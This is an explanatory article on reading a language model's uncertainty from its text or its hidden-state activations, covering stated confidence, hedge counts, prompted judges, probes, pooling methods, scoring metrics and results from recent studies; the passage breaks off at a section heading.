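# Reading a language model's uncertainty from its text or from its activations

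## What does it mean to read a model's uncertainty from text or from activations?

A large language model is a program that continues text. When it answers a question, a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. Uncertainty quantification tries to flag answers that may be wrong. A text readout uses only what the model wrote, including any remarks about confidence, to estimate whether an answer is correct. An activation readout makes the same estimate from the activations, which are the numbers the model computed while writing. Comparing the two requires knowing what information each one uses and exactly what it is supposed to predict.

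### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer draws on the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and adds an update, as described in the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026). A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The same question gets the same answer if the model always picks the most likely token, but the answer can vary if the model picks at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

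Activations contain far more information than text. For each token that someone reads in the output, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, computes about 131,000 hidden-state numbers (4,096 in each of its 32 layers).

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. It contains intermediate steps, false starts and checks. Every token in it has hidden states, so both text and activations are available throughout the trace.

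### The label

To train or test a readout, researchers collect questions with known answers, let the model answer them, and mark each final answer correct or incorrect. The readout has to predict that mark, which is cruder than it looks. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) use another language model to mark forecasts of news events, because a model may answer "the FBI" where the answer key has "Federal Bureau of Investigation". In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) use a different rule for one of their tasks, where the model has to give the catalogue number of a security weakness or attack technique. The answer counts as an error if it contains a number that does not exist, but a real number for the wrong weakness is marked correct. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often leave such rules implicit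 and that researchers then compare the results as if "correct" had one meaning.

Even a clean label doesn't show why a final answer is wrong. The problem may have been beyond the model, another attempt might have succeeded, or a single bad step may have spoiled a trace the model could otherwise have completed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and Miehling (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that the usual label does not distinguish these cases. A predictor trained on it can therefore flag a wrong answer without indicating what went wrong.

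### What each signal needs

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) sort methods by how much of the model the user can access. Black-box methods use the text, gray-box methods also use the token probabilities, and white-box methods use the model's internal states. White-box access generally requires running the model on one's own machines, which the makers of proprietary models do not allow.

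The obvious way to read a model's uncertainty from text alone is to ask for its confidence, and the confidence it reports is called stated confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates confidence given as a number from confidence inferred from hedging words such as "probably". A text reader is a separate classifier or language model that reads the question and the reasoning and predicts whether the answer is correct, without relying on the model's self-report. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a very simple one, which weights the words in the first reasoning step by how rare they are and feeds the result to logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier. A text reader can also be a strong language model that works through the problem itself. If a probe beats the simple reader,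 that is little evidence of how it would compare with the strong model.

Token probabilities are an intermediate case between text and activations. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this makes long answers look uncertain just because they are long, so many methods average the tokens' log probabilities instead. A deeper problem is that the probability is of a particular wording, not of the claim it expresses. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, observe that a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work is confident about the vaccine, not about a string of words. When a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even if the model almost always makes the same claim.

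Repeated sampling gets around this. One asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, which Kuhn and colleagues test by checking whether each answer implies the other.
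3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups. Entropy is zero when one meaning has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

In their example, a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94. But the two Paris answers now form one group with probability 0.9, so the entropy over meanings falls to 0.33.

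*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), from the Oxford research group OATML, recommends about five samples and estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. It also offers a variant that needs only the text, because it counts the answers in each group instead of adding their probabilities.

Reading uncertainty from hidden states requires the most access to the model. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden states as input, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. Many probes simply compute a weighted sum of the numbers at one layer.

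Probes do not necessarily predict better than text readers, even though the hidden state contains at least as much information about the model's uncertainty as the text. Liang and colleagues show that the hidden state determines the token probabilities, which in turn determine the distribution over meanings, so information can only be lost along the way. But a small classifier may fail to extract the information in the hidden state. Li and colleagues add that noise can obscure the useful signal, and that much of that signal may already be available from the output. A text reader can also use its own knowledge. For example, one that multiplies correctly can catch an arithmetic error even when nothing inside the model indicated doubt.

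### Three targets under one word

In this literature, "uncertainty" can refer to whether the answer is correct, which answer the model will give, or how much its answers would vary across repeated samples. A readout can predict one of these well and another badly.

Predicting which answer a model will give is different from predicting whether that answer is correct. Halfway through a reasoning trace, a probe might correctly predict that the model will choose option B, even though B is wrong. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two ways of predicting the final answers of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. One is a probe, and the other is forced answering, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. Neither method tests whether the answer is correct, since a model can commit early to a mistake.

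Spread, or how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, is a different quantity. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a model that returns Paris every time someone asks for the capital of France, and another that returns Naples, then Rome, then Berlin. They trained probes to predict from the hidden states of a single run whether semantic entropy would be high or low, and compared them with probes trained to predict correctness. The spread probes can be trained without knowing the correct answers, because their labels come from sampling ten answers per question. Both kinds of probe read activations, so the phrase "a probe for uncertainty" in a paper may refer to either. Liang and colleagues reserve "uncertainty" for spread and use "confidence" for the model's belief that its answer is right.

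Spread often indicates whether an answer is correct, since a model that makes something up tends to make up something different each time. It fails when the model is consistently wrong. A model that had learned a false capital for France would answer Rome every time, with a semantic entropy of zero. OATML lists false facts acquired in training, along with deliberate deception, among the errors its method will not catch.

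A model can be wrong with high certainty even when it knows the answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, picked trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put the same questions in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. The models now got some of the questions wrong, and between 10 and 40 per cent of those wrong answers still scored above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The models were fairly small, at 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

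In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model represents uncertainty separately from correctness. They sorted answers to multiple-choice questions by whether the model was confident and whether it was correct. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into thousands of separate features, to find which features were associated with each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features were more active only when the model was uncertain, 255 only when it was confidently wrong, and 102 in both situations. They conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model, but this may be too strong, because the counts come from comparing only the most and least certain quarters of the questions. When they instead split all the questions at the median, only 7.5 per cent of the features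 linked only to confident errors stayed in that category, and most of the others moved into the group linked to both situations.

### Scoring a readout

Suppose a readout scores four answers. The two correct ones get 0.9 and 0.6, and the two incorrect ones get 0.8 and 0.4.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. Here, three of the four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the correct answer scored 0.6 and the incorrect one scored 0.8. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

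Halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. But half of the answers are correct, so the mean confidence goes from too high (0.675) to too low (0.3375). AUROC measures ranking and does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and the observed share of correct answers.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures that agreement. After sorting the answers into bins by score, one averages the gaps between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its number of answers. With two answers per bin, the original scores give gaps of 0 and 0.35, for an ECE of 0.175. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower values are better for both measures.

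| Scores for correct answers | Scores for incorrect answers | AUROC | Mean confidence | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.175 | 0.2425 |
| 0.45, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.3375 | 0.1625 | 0.2481 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The readout in the bottom row gives every answer a score of 0.5. Its ECE is perfect, but it is useless for finding errors. ECE also depends on the bins. Putting each of the original four answers in its own bin raises ECE from 0.175 to 0.425. The halving barely changes ECE, because ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Rescaling the scores using fresh data can often fix poor calibration, but as Sarfati and colleagues note, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can change AUROC.

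A readout can reach a high AUROC by recognising which questions are hard, even if it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets nine answers right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. A readout that gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.3 to every answer to the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty answers, counting ties as half. It scores only 0.5 on a within-question comparison, which compares correct answers with incorrect answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison for probes.

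### Where the methods come from

In Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters judge their own proposed answers, and used the probability of "True" as the confidence score. They also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before answering it, but the predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. The same year, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answers to addition and subtraction problems. They compared this written confidence with the model's token probabilities using the Brier score, where lower is better. The written confidence scored better on questions with several right answers (0.220 against 0.374) but worse on multiplication and division (0.155 against 0.104). In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*,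 Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a language model's hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, and always tested it on a topic absent from its training data. Its accuracy averaged 71 to 83 per cent depending on the model, compared with about 54 per cent for a similar classifier using BERT, an older and smaller text model.

These are early results. The models are several generations old, BERT is a weak text reader by present standards, and a one-line statement about chemistry is very different from a reasoning trace. The question has changed too. Li and colleagues object that studies of hidden states typically report how well a probe does on its own, and often compare it with simple output-side methods. They instead measure how much AUROC rises when an activation readout is added to a baseline that already uses the text and other easily obtained signals.

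## How is each kind of readout built?

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24 and it writes: "17 × 20 is 340, and 17 × 4 is probably 68. Wait, let me check: 4 × 17 = 68. So the total is 398." The correct answer is 408, so this trace is labeled "incorrect", and a good readout should give it a low score. A text readout computes that score from the three sentences, while an activation readout uses the model's hidden states for them.

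### Asking for a judgement

Stated confidence is the easiest readout to build. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) prompts the model to end with an answer and a percentage, then divides the percentage by 100. Sarfati and colleagues ask the model for a number between 0 and 1 and tell it that the Brier score will decide its reward, so a confident mistake lowers the reward more than a hesitant one. If the model gave 398 as its answer in the example trace, with 90 per cent confidence, the readout would be 0.9. Researchers can also train the model to state better-calibrated numbers by including the Brier score in its reward, but that changes the model as well as the readout.

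A prompted judge is another language model that is given the question and the trace and prompted to assess whether the final answer is correct. Its score is either a number it generates or the probability it assigns to the word "yes". It needs no training, so it needs no labelled examples. In the example, a judge that adds 340 and 68 will catch the mistake, but one that responds only to tone can use little more than the words "probably" and "wait".

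The choice of judge therefore matters a good deal. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) gave outside judges traces from seven reasoning models and asked whether the final response would be harmful. The design is the same as for predicting correctness, though the target is different. AUROC across the seven models ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 with Qwen3-8B as judge, and from 0.75 to 0.86 with the larger Qwen3-Next-80B, which did better on every model.

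### Training a reader on the text

The simplest trained reader counts words. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns a trace into one number per vocabulary word. That number is the word's count in the trace multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of training traces and n is the number that contain the word. If "wait" occurs in 500 of 1,000 traces and "probably" in 100, each "wait" counts for 0.69 and each "probably" for 2.30. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each word from the labelled traces, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a probability.

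Such a reader ignores almost all word order and cannot do addition, but it is still a useful check on a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies one to the question alone, using single words and adjacent word pairs. It counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe outperforms this reader, because otherwise the probe may just have picked up the topic.

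In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labelled what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as pressing a pupil for reasoning, and briefly explained each label. Ahtisham and colleagues reduced 30,300 explanations to counts of 3,227 words and trained five kinds of classifier to predict from those counts whether the label matched the one from human experts. The best classifier, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged.

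That figure may be optimistic. The paper describes a random split into training and test data, with no grouping by utterance. Since four models labelled the same utterances, explanations of the same utterance could appear in both sets. The explanations are also short justifications that accompany a label, quite unlike a long reasoning trace.

A fine-tuned reader takes word order into account. It starts as a pretrained model, either a full language model or an encoder such as BERT, which turns text into vectors but doesn't generate text. Researchers add a small output layer that produces a single score, then adjust the weights using labelled traces. The reader computes its own hidden states, but it is still a text readout because it needs only the text from the model it assesses.

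### Hedging, backtracking and length

Researchers also choose features by hand, most often words that express doubt. Ahtisham and colleagues found that faulty explanations were five times more likely to use hedges such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to use words such as "think" and "realize". Correct explanations used "because" and "therefore" more often. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) likewise reports that incorrect responses have a higher density of hedges and of "thinking" words such as "alternatively" and "however".

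A signal can differ clearly on average between right and wrong answers and still be poor at detecting errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged unprompted in 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. But three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so hedging gave an AUROC of only 0.56.

Counting hedges in the reasoning trace works better than that. Pandey and colleagues divide the number of hedges by one more than the number of checking phrases, on the idea that doubt matters less if the model followed it up. In the multiplication trace, "probably" is a hedge and "let me check" is a check, so the ratio is 1/(1+1) = 0.5. The researchers build separate word lists for each model. Language models propose seed words for hedging and for checking. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together,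 then sorts phrases from 90 unlabelled traces by which set of seeds they are closer to.

They tested the ratio on seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Its mean AUROC was 0.751, close to the 0.745 for stated confidence, and adding the two after putting them on a common scale gave 0.790. Traces with no hedges were right 96.1 per cent of the time, against roughly 80 per cent overall. Some of this gap is probably due to question difficulty, since a short trace on an easy question has fewer chances to contain a hedge. The rule also depends heavily on the model's style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no hedges in 53.3 per cent of its traces, whereas only seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 775 traces had no hedges, and four of those seven were right.

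Word lists don't account for how a word is used in context. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts "approximately", "often" and "in some cases" as uncertainty markers, though in a maths solution they may simply state facts. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instead has a language model extract the hedges and instructs it to skip anything specific to the sentence's content.

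Backtracking is harder still to interpret. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) counts sentences with "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words, because later in a sentence these words often have nothing to do with reconsidering. Even so, "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after the model's answer had settled. In the example trace, "Wait" introduces a check of a step that was already right, and the mistake comes afterwards.

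Trace length and the position of the answer can be measured without a dictionary. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* finds that shorter responses from reasoning models are more accurate, and trace length alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.696 in Pandey and colleagues' tests. The position of the answer is how far into the trace it first appears, which here is the last sentence. It also affects what a test measures, because the task is easier for a reader that has seen a draft answer. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer mid-trace. After dropping those traces and others with no usable stated confidence, Sarfati and colleagues had only 423 of 2,960 test traces left for a comparison without drafts.

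### Scoring a trace against the possible answers

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, ignore individual words and measure whether the reasoning moves towards one of the candidate answers. Their main experiment uses multiple-choice questions with four options and goes as follows:

1. Give the model the question without the options, and sample four reasoning traces.
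2. Cut each trace into windows of 30 words, with a new window starting every 15 words, and convert each window into a vector with an embedding model.
3. Convert the text of each option into a vector in the same way. These fixed vectors are the answer anchors.
4. Take the second-to-last window of each trace and measure its cosine distance to every anchor, which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way. Average over the four traces to get a distance D for each option.
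5. Pick the closest option, and give it the confidence exp(βD) divided by the sum of exp(βD) over all the options.

Only β is fitted, and fitting it requires questions with known answers. It should be negative, so that a smaller distance means a higher probability. With β = −40 and distances of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40, the closest option gets a confidence of 0.85. The same steps, minus the averaging, work on a single trace.

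On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, AUROC was 0.82 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, it was 0.71 for Gemini and 0.75 for Claude. Most of this performance came from the distances. A classifier that used only other features of the same four traces, mainly how well their answers agreed, scored between 0.52 and 0.61. These scores measure how well the method predicts whether the option closest to the trace is correct, and that option may differ from the answer the model wrote. The GPQA result for Gemini covers only 117 of 198 questions, because Boubnovski Martell and colleagues dropped those where they could not extract a short answer from every trace.

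They chose the second-to-last window in advance because the last one often just restates the answer. When they tried the last window on GPQA, β was positive for both models, meaning the correct option tended to be farther from that window than the other options were. They attribute this to the last window being close to whichever option the model chose, right or wrong. That explanation seems incomplete, because closeness to the chosen option would make β positive only if the model chose correctly less often than chance.

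### Signals from token probabilities

Access to token probabilities provides more features. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, compute the model's uncertainty at every token, including the entropy of its next-token probabilities, and treat the result as a curve. They summarise each curve by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how well a straight line fits it, then pass these numbers to logistic regression. For a small Qwen 2.5 model, this method had an AUROC of 0.807 on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and 0.519, which is close to guessing, on logic puzzles (ProntoQA).

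Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, instead prompt the model a second time by adding the words "The final answer is" to the finished reasoning and letting the model complete the sentence. The new answer matched the original on 87.6 per cent of correct traces and 24.7 per cent of incorrect ones. If the model in the example wrote 408 this time, the mismatch with 398 would be a strong warning. Their classifier combines this match with the probabilities of the new answer and a summary of token uncertainty along the trace.

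### From a hidden state to a probability

The standard probe is logistic regression on a hidden state h:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight from w, adds the results and a constant b, and maps the sum to a value p between 0 and 1. For example, with a hidden state of only three numbers, h = (1, 2, −1), weights w = (0.5, −0.8, 0.3) and b = 0.4, the sum is −1.0 and p is 0.27. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for a correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for an incorrect one. With p at 0.27, the loss for the wrong answer 398 is 0.31, but it would have been 1.31 if the answer had been right.

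No rule determines in advance which layer h should come from, so researchers usually search for the best one. Sarfati and colleagues tried 756 combinations, covering all 36 layers of a forecasting model, seven positions in the trace and three ways of combining tokens. Readouts from layers 19 to 24 ranked answers best. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses layer 31 of 80 in a Llama model.

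The search can inflate the result, since the best of several hundred scores on one test set is partly luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data. Sarfati and colleagues used a separate validation set to choose the layer for two GLM models. For their forecasting model, however, they appear to have picked layer 21 from a grid scored on the same 302 test questions as the headline result. Chrabąszcz and colleagues avoid choosing a single layer by training a small probe on each of several layers and a further classifier that combines the probes' outputs.

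### Choosing or combining tokens

A trace has a hidden state for every token, but a simple probe takes only one vector as input. That vector can be the hidden state at the last token, which draws on everything before it, or it can be pooled, meaning combined from the states of many tokens. The table gives the pooling formulas that Sarfati and colleagues use, along with the last-token option. In the formulas, h_i is the hidden state of token i out of N. The last column gives the number of parameters to train when each hidden state has 4,096 entries.

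| Method | What the classifier receives | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | h_N | 4,097 |
| Mean pooling | (1/N) Σ h_i | 4,097 |
| Attention pooling | Σ a_i h_i, where a_i = exp(q·h_i) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j) | 8,193 |
| Covariance pooling | (1/N) Σ (Lᵀh_i)(Rᵀh_i)ᵀ | 528,385 |

Mean pooling gives every token equal weight, so one informative token in a long trace barely changes the average. Attention pooling learns a vector q that scores each token, and gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 2, the third gets 79 per cent of the weight. In the example, a useful q would give most of the weight to the tokens around the faulty sum.

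Covariance pooling records which features occur together. Suppose two sequences each have two tokens, with two features per token. In the first sequence, one token has both features and the other has neither, giving (1, 1) and (0, 0). In the second, each token has a different feature, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both means are (0.5, 0.5), but the average product of the two features is 0.5 in the first sequence and 0 in the second. The matrices L and R first shrink each hidden state to 64 numbers, because multiplying all pairs of 4,096 features would give nearly 17 million products. The interpretability company Goodfire proposed the method for models of DNA in *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*.

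More flexible pooling does not always help. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) finds attention pooling consistently worse than mean pooling in one safety-monitoring task. It notes that attention pooling must also learn which tokens matter, which is hard when examples are rare. Sarfati and colleagues found that attention probes ranked forecasts well but were overconfident, while covariance probes ranked them equally well and were better calibrated.

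Studies conflict on whether probes work better on the last token or on activations pooled across tokens. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that last-token probes predicted harmful responses with a mean AUROC of 0.72. Mean pooling reached 0.91, and max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each feature across the tokens, reached 0.93. But for other concepts, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that the last token works better than max pooling in every case.

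Differences between training and test conditions explain at least part of this. The second study learned its weights at the last token and then applied them to every token, where hidden states can look quite different. In the first, many of the probes were trained on ready-made templates rather than the model's own traces. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained on the model's own traces, the last-token average over the seven models rose to 0.86, against 0.96 for max pooling. Neither result is about correctness, for which Sarfati and colleagues themselves use covariance pooling for forecasts and the last token before the final answer for maths.

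A probe can also have too many inputs for its data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* has 784 examples and 2,048 numbers per hidden state, so logistic regression could fit almost any labels, even wrong ones. The paper therefore uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and keeps 16 of them before fitting the probe. The large number of hidden-state values causes a different problem when researchers add text features to a probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* combined a handful of text features with 24,576 hidden-state numbers, and the text features received 0.011 per cent of the weight in an early batch of questions. The combined probe then scored about the same as one without them, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the text is useless.

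### Calibration and splitting the data

A classifier's output lies between 0 and 1 but is not necessarily a trustworthy probability. Three common corrections use extra labelled answers. Temperature scaling divides the sum z by a single number T before applying σ, so with T = 2 an output of 0.95 falls to about 0.81. Platt scaling fits both a multiplier for z and a constant to add. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which is more flexible but needs more data. Sarfati and colleagues apply none of these corrections to their probes. They stop training when validation loss is lowest and report the raw probabilities.

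Class weights can distort a classifier's probabilities, which is easy to miss. When most answers are correct, researchers often give the incorrect ones extra weight in training so that the classifier does not ignore them. The classifier then learns probabilities as if half the answers were wrong. If 80 per cent are actually correct, an answer that should get a probability of 0.8 gets about 0.5. AUROC is largely unaffected, but the probabilities are miscalibrated unless someone corrects them.

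The data also need to be split by question, with all traces for a question kept together in either the training set or the test set. Suppose the model answers 17 × 24 ten times and gets it wrong eight times. If seven of these traces go into training and three into the test, a classifier can learn that traces that mention 17 × 24 are probably wrong, and score well on the test without learning anything that applies to a new question. Hidden states encode the question in great detail, so probes are at least as vulnerable to this problem as classifiers that use word counts.

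Yu and colleagues divide the questions into five groups, train a classifier on four, score the answers in the fifth, and rotate until every answer has a score from a classifier that was not trained on its question. They also use only the training groups to compute the averages for standardising the features. Sarfati and colleagues have 3,020 test forecasts but only 302 questions, so they compute error bars by resampling whole questions. Treating the forecasts as independent would make the error bars too narrow.

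### Probing intermediate answers

A long trace may reach several answers before the final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on these intermediate answers. They cut each trace wherever a paragraph contained a word such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively", and merged any piece without an answer into the nearest piece that had one. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answers and compared them with the correct one. The probe receives the last-layer hidden state at the last token of the piece. It can have a hidden layer of its own, but in many cases the search over settings chose a linear probe.

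They tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on three maths datasets and one of logic puzzles. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the harder MATH benchmark, 0.80 on problems from the AIME competition and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. The best probe, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, had an AUROC above 0.9. ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 over all the models and datasets. On new data, calibration held up less well than ranking. The 8-billion model's MATH probe still had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, but its ECE was 0.28.

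Zhang and colleagues also took hidden states from earlier in each piece, before the answer appeared. Probe accuracy was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through, 69 per cent at the halfway point and 79 per cent at its peak. They then stopped the reasoning once a probe gave an intermediate answer a high enough score, which cut token use by up to 24 per cent without making the model's answers less accurate. The experiments do not show that the probe's signal is missing from the text, because no text reader scored the same pieces.

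### Following the signal through the trace

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early a probe can predict the final result. Qwen3-8B answered 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest of five difficulty levels and half from the two hardest. At each of ten points between the 4th and the 512th token, David pooled the last-layer hidden states of the latest four tokens, reduced them with PCA and trained a logistic probe. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.84. A baseline that used next-token entropy and length reached 0.59 at best.

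Four tokens hold hardly any reasoning, so the probe must mostly be using the question. The experiment's design makes this easy, because the model solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. Knowing only which half a problem came from would therefore give an AUROC of 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half.

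David also stopped every answer at 512 tokens, and 566 traces reached that limit. The accuracies imply about 620 wrong answers in total, so many may have been wrong only because the model was cut off. The probe would then be predicting long solutions as much as mistaken ones. The cap does not affect David's explanation of why AUROC falls later in the trace, which is that easy problems finish early and the remaining ones are harder to tell apart.

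Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran their probe at every token and studied the resulting curve of scores. Probes on single tokens were very unstable, with the score changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. To steady it, they used a running form of max pooling, which gives the probe at each token the largest value each feature has reached so far. A second classifier uses properties of the curve, such as its trend, its peaks and how often it crosses its own average.

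A single score for the whole trace gave an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. The curve features added about 6 points on MATH and 20 on GSM8K when the second classifier was trained on the same dataset. Some of that gain comes from extra labels, because the original probe had been trained on a different collection of maths solutions. On GSM8K, the gains were largest for the models with the weakest probes, possibly in part because the second classifier was reversing the probe's scores. A probe with an AUROC of 0.31 ranks answers backwards, and reversing its scores would alone raise the AUROC to 0.69.

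Predictions of maths errors were close to their best after the first 5 per cent of the trace. As in David's study, this early accuracy could come largely from the question, since the features also cover the part of the curve computed over the prompt. Sarfati and colleagues' probes reach an AUROC of about 0.76 on forecasts using the question alone, at the end of the prompt and before any reasoning. Every attempt at a question has the same hidden states at that point, so a probe cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one.

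### Labels, computation and access

| Design | Labels | Extra computation per answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None | A few tokens | Text |
| Hedge ratio | None, but 90 sample traces per model | Matching words | Trace |
| Word counts | Graded answers | Almost none | Text |
| Fine-tuned reader | Graded answers | One pass through the reader | Text |
| Prompted judge | None | One pass, or a full solution | Text |
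| Answer anchors | Known answers, to fit one number | Embedding the windows; four traces in the main experiment | Trace and candidate answers |
| Asking again after the trace | Graded answers | About 2 per cent more time | Token probabilities |
| Probe | Graded answers | A weighted sum, or somewhat more with pooling | Hidden states |

The number of training labels varies widely. Zhang and colleagues cap their training sets at 1,000 examples, while Sarfati and colleagues train their GLM probes on 11,835 traces from 3,945 questions. Small classifiers on well-chosen features can work with fewer labels. The re-asking part of Yu and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.736 with 1 per cent of the available labels, against 0.796 with all of them. Labelling takes almost no work for maths problems with a known answer, but far more for individual steps. One probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State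 Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* predicts, at each step, the share of new attempts continued from that point that would succeed, so each label requires sampling several continuations.

In Yu and colleagues' measurements, asking the model again took 1.02 times as long as a plain answer, and sampling eight answers took 2.39 times as long. A linear probe takes even less time if the software captures the hidden states as the model writes. Otherwise the model has to process the whole text again. Storage can be the larger burden during development. For a model with 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, storing every layer's hidden states for a 1,000-token trace takes about 295 megabytes at two bytes per number, while a single mean-pooled vector takes 8 kilobytes.

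Some commercial services that withhold hidden states also restrict text readers by returning a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, the hedge ratio's mean AUROC was 0.767 for the four models with full traces and 0.729 for the three with summaries.

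## Which predicts correctness better on the same answers?

Probes usually predict correctness better than simple text readers, though often only slightly, and a strong text reader can match or beat them. A fair comparison requires scoring both on the same answers, because AUROC and accuracy change with the mix of easy and hard questions. Most studies that do this use small open models, and their text readers range from word counts to a reasoning model that can solve the problem itself. The result also depends on the measure used. On forecasts of news events, Sarfati and colleagues found that probes and text readers ranked answers about equally well but differed in calibration.

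### Probes against BERT on maths problems

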